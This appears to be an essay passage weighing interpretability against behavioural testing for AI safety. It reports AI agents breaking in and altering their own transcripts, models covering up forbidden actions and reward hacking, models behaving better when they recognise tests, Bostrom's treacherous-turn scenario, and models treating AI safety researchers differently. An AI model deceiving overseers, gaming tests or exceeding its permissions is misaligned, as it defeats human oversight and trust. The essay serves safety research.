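In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that it now favoured work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

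The teams' own statements mostly suggest that understanding models turned out to be too hard, rather than that good models made it seem unnecessary. Google DeepMind was "disappointed" by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and agents. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating activations into text was going better.

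Stronger models also gave both teams more urgent things to explain. Lindsey listed cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also worried that models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given a similar warning a day earlier in its *Technical primer* (2026).

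DeepMind does give a weaker form of the first explanation in its statement, arguing that researchers can do useful work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. This claim is about what safety work requires and doesn't rest on the models' good behaviour. But interpretability researchers are unlikely to call their own subject unnecessary, and their statements don't show how executives decide what to fund. Nguyen argues that scaling removed the need to understand networks in order to improve them. That may still be true for the much larger number of people who build models for performance.

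Companies used interpretability tools more as ambitions for the research shrank. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Monitors based on similar tools now run on its deployed models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This falls short of the 2027 goal, and 2027 is less than a month away. Google DeepMind has put safeguards based on model internals into its products. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire cited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents when it introduced its detector, using a failure to promote interpretability.

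Yet nobody seems to have looked inside the model responsible for that incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. The word "interpretability" does not occur in METR's 91-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts were imperfect evidence, because the agents had researched how to alter them, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. A word count is a crude measure of what investigators did, and Henry concedes that current interpretability tools may not have coped with such a long and complicated episode. But keeping a copy of the model that researchers could run would at least have let them try those tools.

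### Why a bridge's record is worth more

A bridge that has carried traffic for 50 years will probably carry similar traffic tomorrow. Engineers know the physics, and the bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. A model that can detect tests may behave differently during them, in which case its test results don't describe its behaviour in use.

The 3/*n* rule can be adjusted for models that recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate *m* in other tests and in real use. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on *m* is about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them and 3% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no bound. London's defence of accurate but unexplained systems has the same problem, because it relies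 on trials that resemble real use.

According to DeepMind's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests in 2025. Lindsey's team suspected that the model had become better at recognising the tests. They compared its activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model took the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

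The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower, because interfering with a model's activations may cause bad behaviour unrelated to tests. DeepMind calls separating these effects a core difficulty of such work. Even so, Anthropic would have been wrong to treat the 0% as proof that it had solved the problem.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

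The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme version in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, early driverless vehicles and military drones cause occasional accidents, which investigators blame on the systems' poor judgement. Some people demand restrictions, but developers build smarter systems and the accidents become rarer. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer. By then, people who predicted disaster have been wrong so often that few still listen to them, and careers and whole industries depend on further progress. Eventually a team tests a far more capable system in a closed environment. It cooperates at every stage, so the team gives it more freedom. But the system has goals its makers would oppose, and it cooperated only to gain that freedom. It acts on those goals once the team can no longer stop it, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

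The first half of the scenario, black-boxing through success, can be compared with events before any turn occurs. So far it fits them poorly. AI agents have caused public incidents, which gave new evidence to people who were already worried, and some of the people closest to the models remain worried despite the models' good behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

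The second half is harder to test. A system with good goals and a patient system with bad ones would pass the same tests, so passing them doesn't change the odds between the two. This also means that good behaviour could never count against Bostrom's hypothesis, and people could raise it about any capable system. A common reply is that deception would develop gradually, so developers would catch clumsy attempts before they faced skilled ones. The attempts at concealment that Lindsey mentions give this reply some support. It is weaker if developers train the clumsy attempts away, because that could teach a model to conceal things better.

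Evaluation awareness doesn't imply that a model has such a plan. The model may behave well in a test merely because it has learned what testers want, but the result is equally uninformative in either case.

### Models that respond to who is asking

A model might also behave differently depending on who is using it. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, a research organisation. Claude Code includes the user's email address in the text the model receives. The researchers used this to present Claude with 280 identities, each with a short note of the person's name and work: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members of the general public. They gave Claude tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating its chance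 of solving a hard problem and grading an answer.

The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI people than with the general public that it would act as it had said. It was also 1.5 points less confident about hard problems, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower.

A few people had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by five points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of a borderline request from her, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of one from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry. When Zhong and colleagues ranked everyone on the roster by the size of the effect, the top five were all among its 23 AI safety researchers. The probability of this in a random ordering is about 1 in 400,000.

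The group matters more than the particular names. When the researchers repeated the experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, AI safety figures again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell came 45th. The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models. Of these, 22 expressed less confidence with her, 16 by a statistically significant margin. Because the researchers picked her for her large effect on Claude, these results are weak evidence of how the other models respond to most people.

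In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials and a possible test in 1.5%, so someone reading it would almost never have noticed the difference.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, and they don't know why the effects exist. They were more concerned that safety tests usually involve made-up people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on real ones. Informal scrutiny is also affected, because a safety researcher who tries out a model under their own name may get slightly different behaviour from everyone else. The people most likely to notice a problem may therefore see less typical behaviour.

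### Whether watching behaviour is enough

Many people would rely on behavioural tests and monitoring rather than study the inside of the model, and the July incident gives them a good argument. Henry recounts OpenAI's statement that the monitoring system it later deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. An existing and fairly simple check had not been used, just as nobody at NASA had plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight.

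DeepMind also advises researchers to begin with prompting, probes and reading a model's reasoning, and to try more complicated methods only when those fail. A harmful plan eventually requires actions, and a monitor can block an action without anyone knowing how the model chose it. Explanations can also do harm, since Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

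This view is probably right for most faults. Nobody needed to look inside GPT-4o to measure its flattery. The view is weakest for behaviour that depends on whether the model thinks it is being checked, because more tests of the same kind won't expose that behaviour. Monitoring real use helps, but it may catch the problem too late if the first serious action can't be undone.

To answer the behavioural view, interpretability methods would have to find such faults more reliably than behavioural methods do, without a hint about where to look. In a small test of this, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips, and asked auditors to identify the motive. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without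 them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

That is a big improvement, but the auditors still miss the motive at least 85% of the time. If one model in five has a hidden motive and the auditors never raise a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has one from 20% to only about 17.5%.

A more convincing demonstration would give two teams the same time, budget, and mix of sound and faulty models, without telling them which were which. One team could study only the models' behaviour, while the other could also examine their internals. The second team would need to find faults that the first missed and raise few false alarms about the sound models. It should also predict how the models would act in real use, so that someone could check the predictions later.

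The Sonnet 4.5 case comes closest so far, because work on the model's internals changed the result of a real check before release. Defenders of behavioural testing could reply that more realistic tests would have revealed the same thing. Developers could, for example, replay tasks from real users, which a model should find hard to tell from real use. But those tasks cover only situations that have already arisen, and developers most want to test dangerous situations that haven't. DeepMind thinks it is very difficult to build realistic enough tests of those situations, at least in the long run. If models learn to recognise tests faster than people can disguise them, the case for studying models' internals becomes much stronger.
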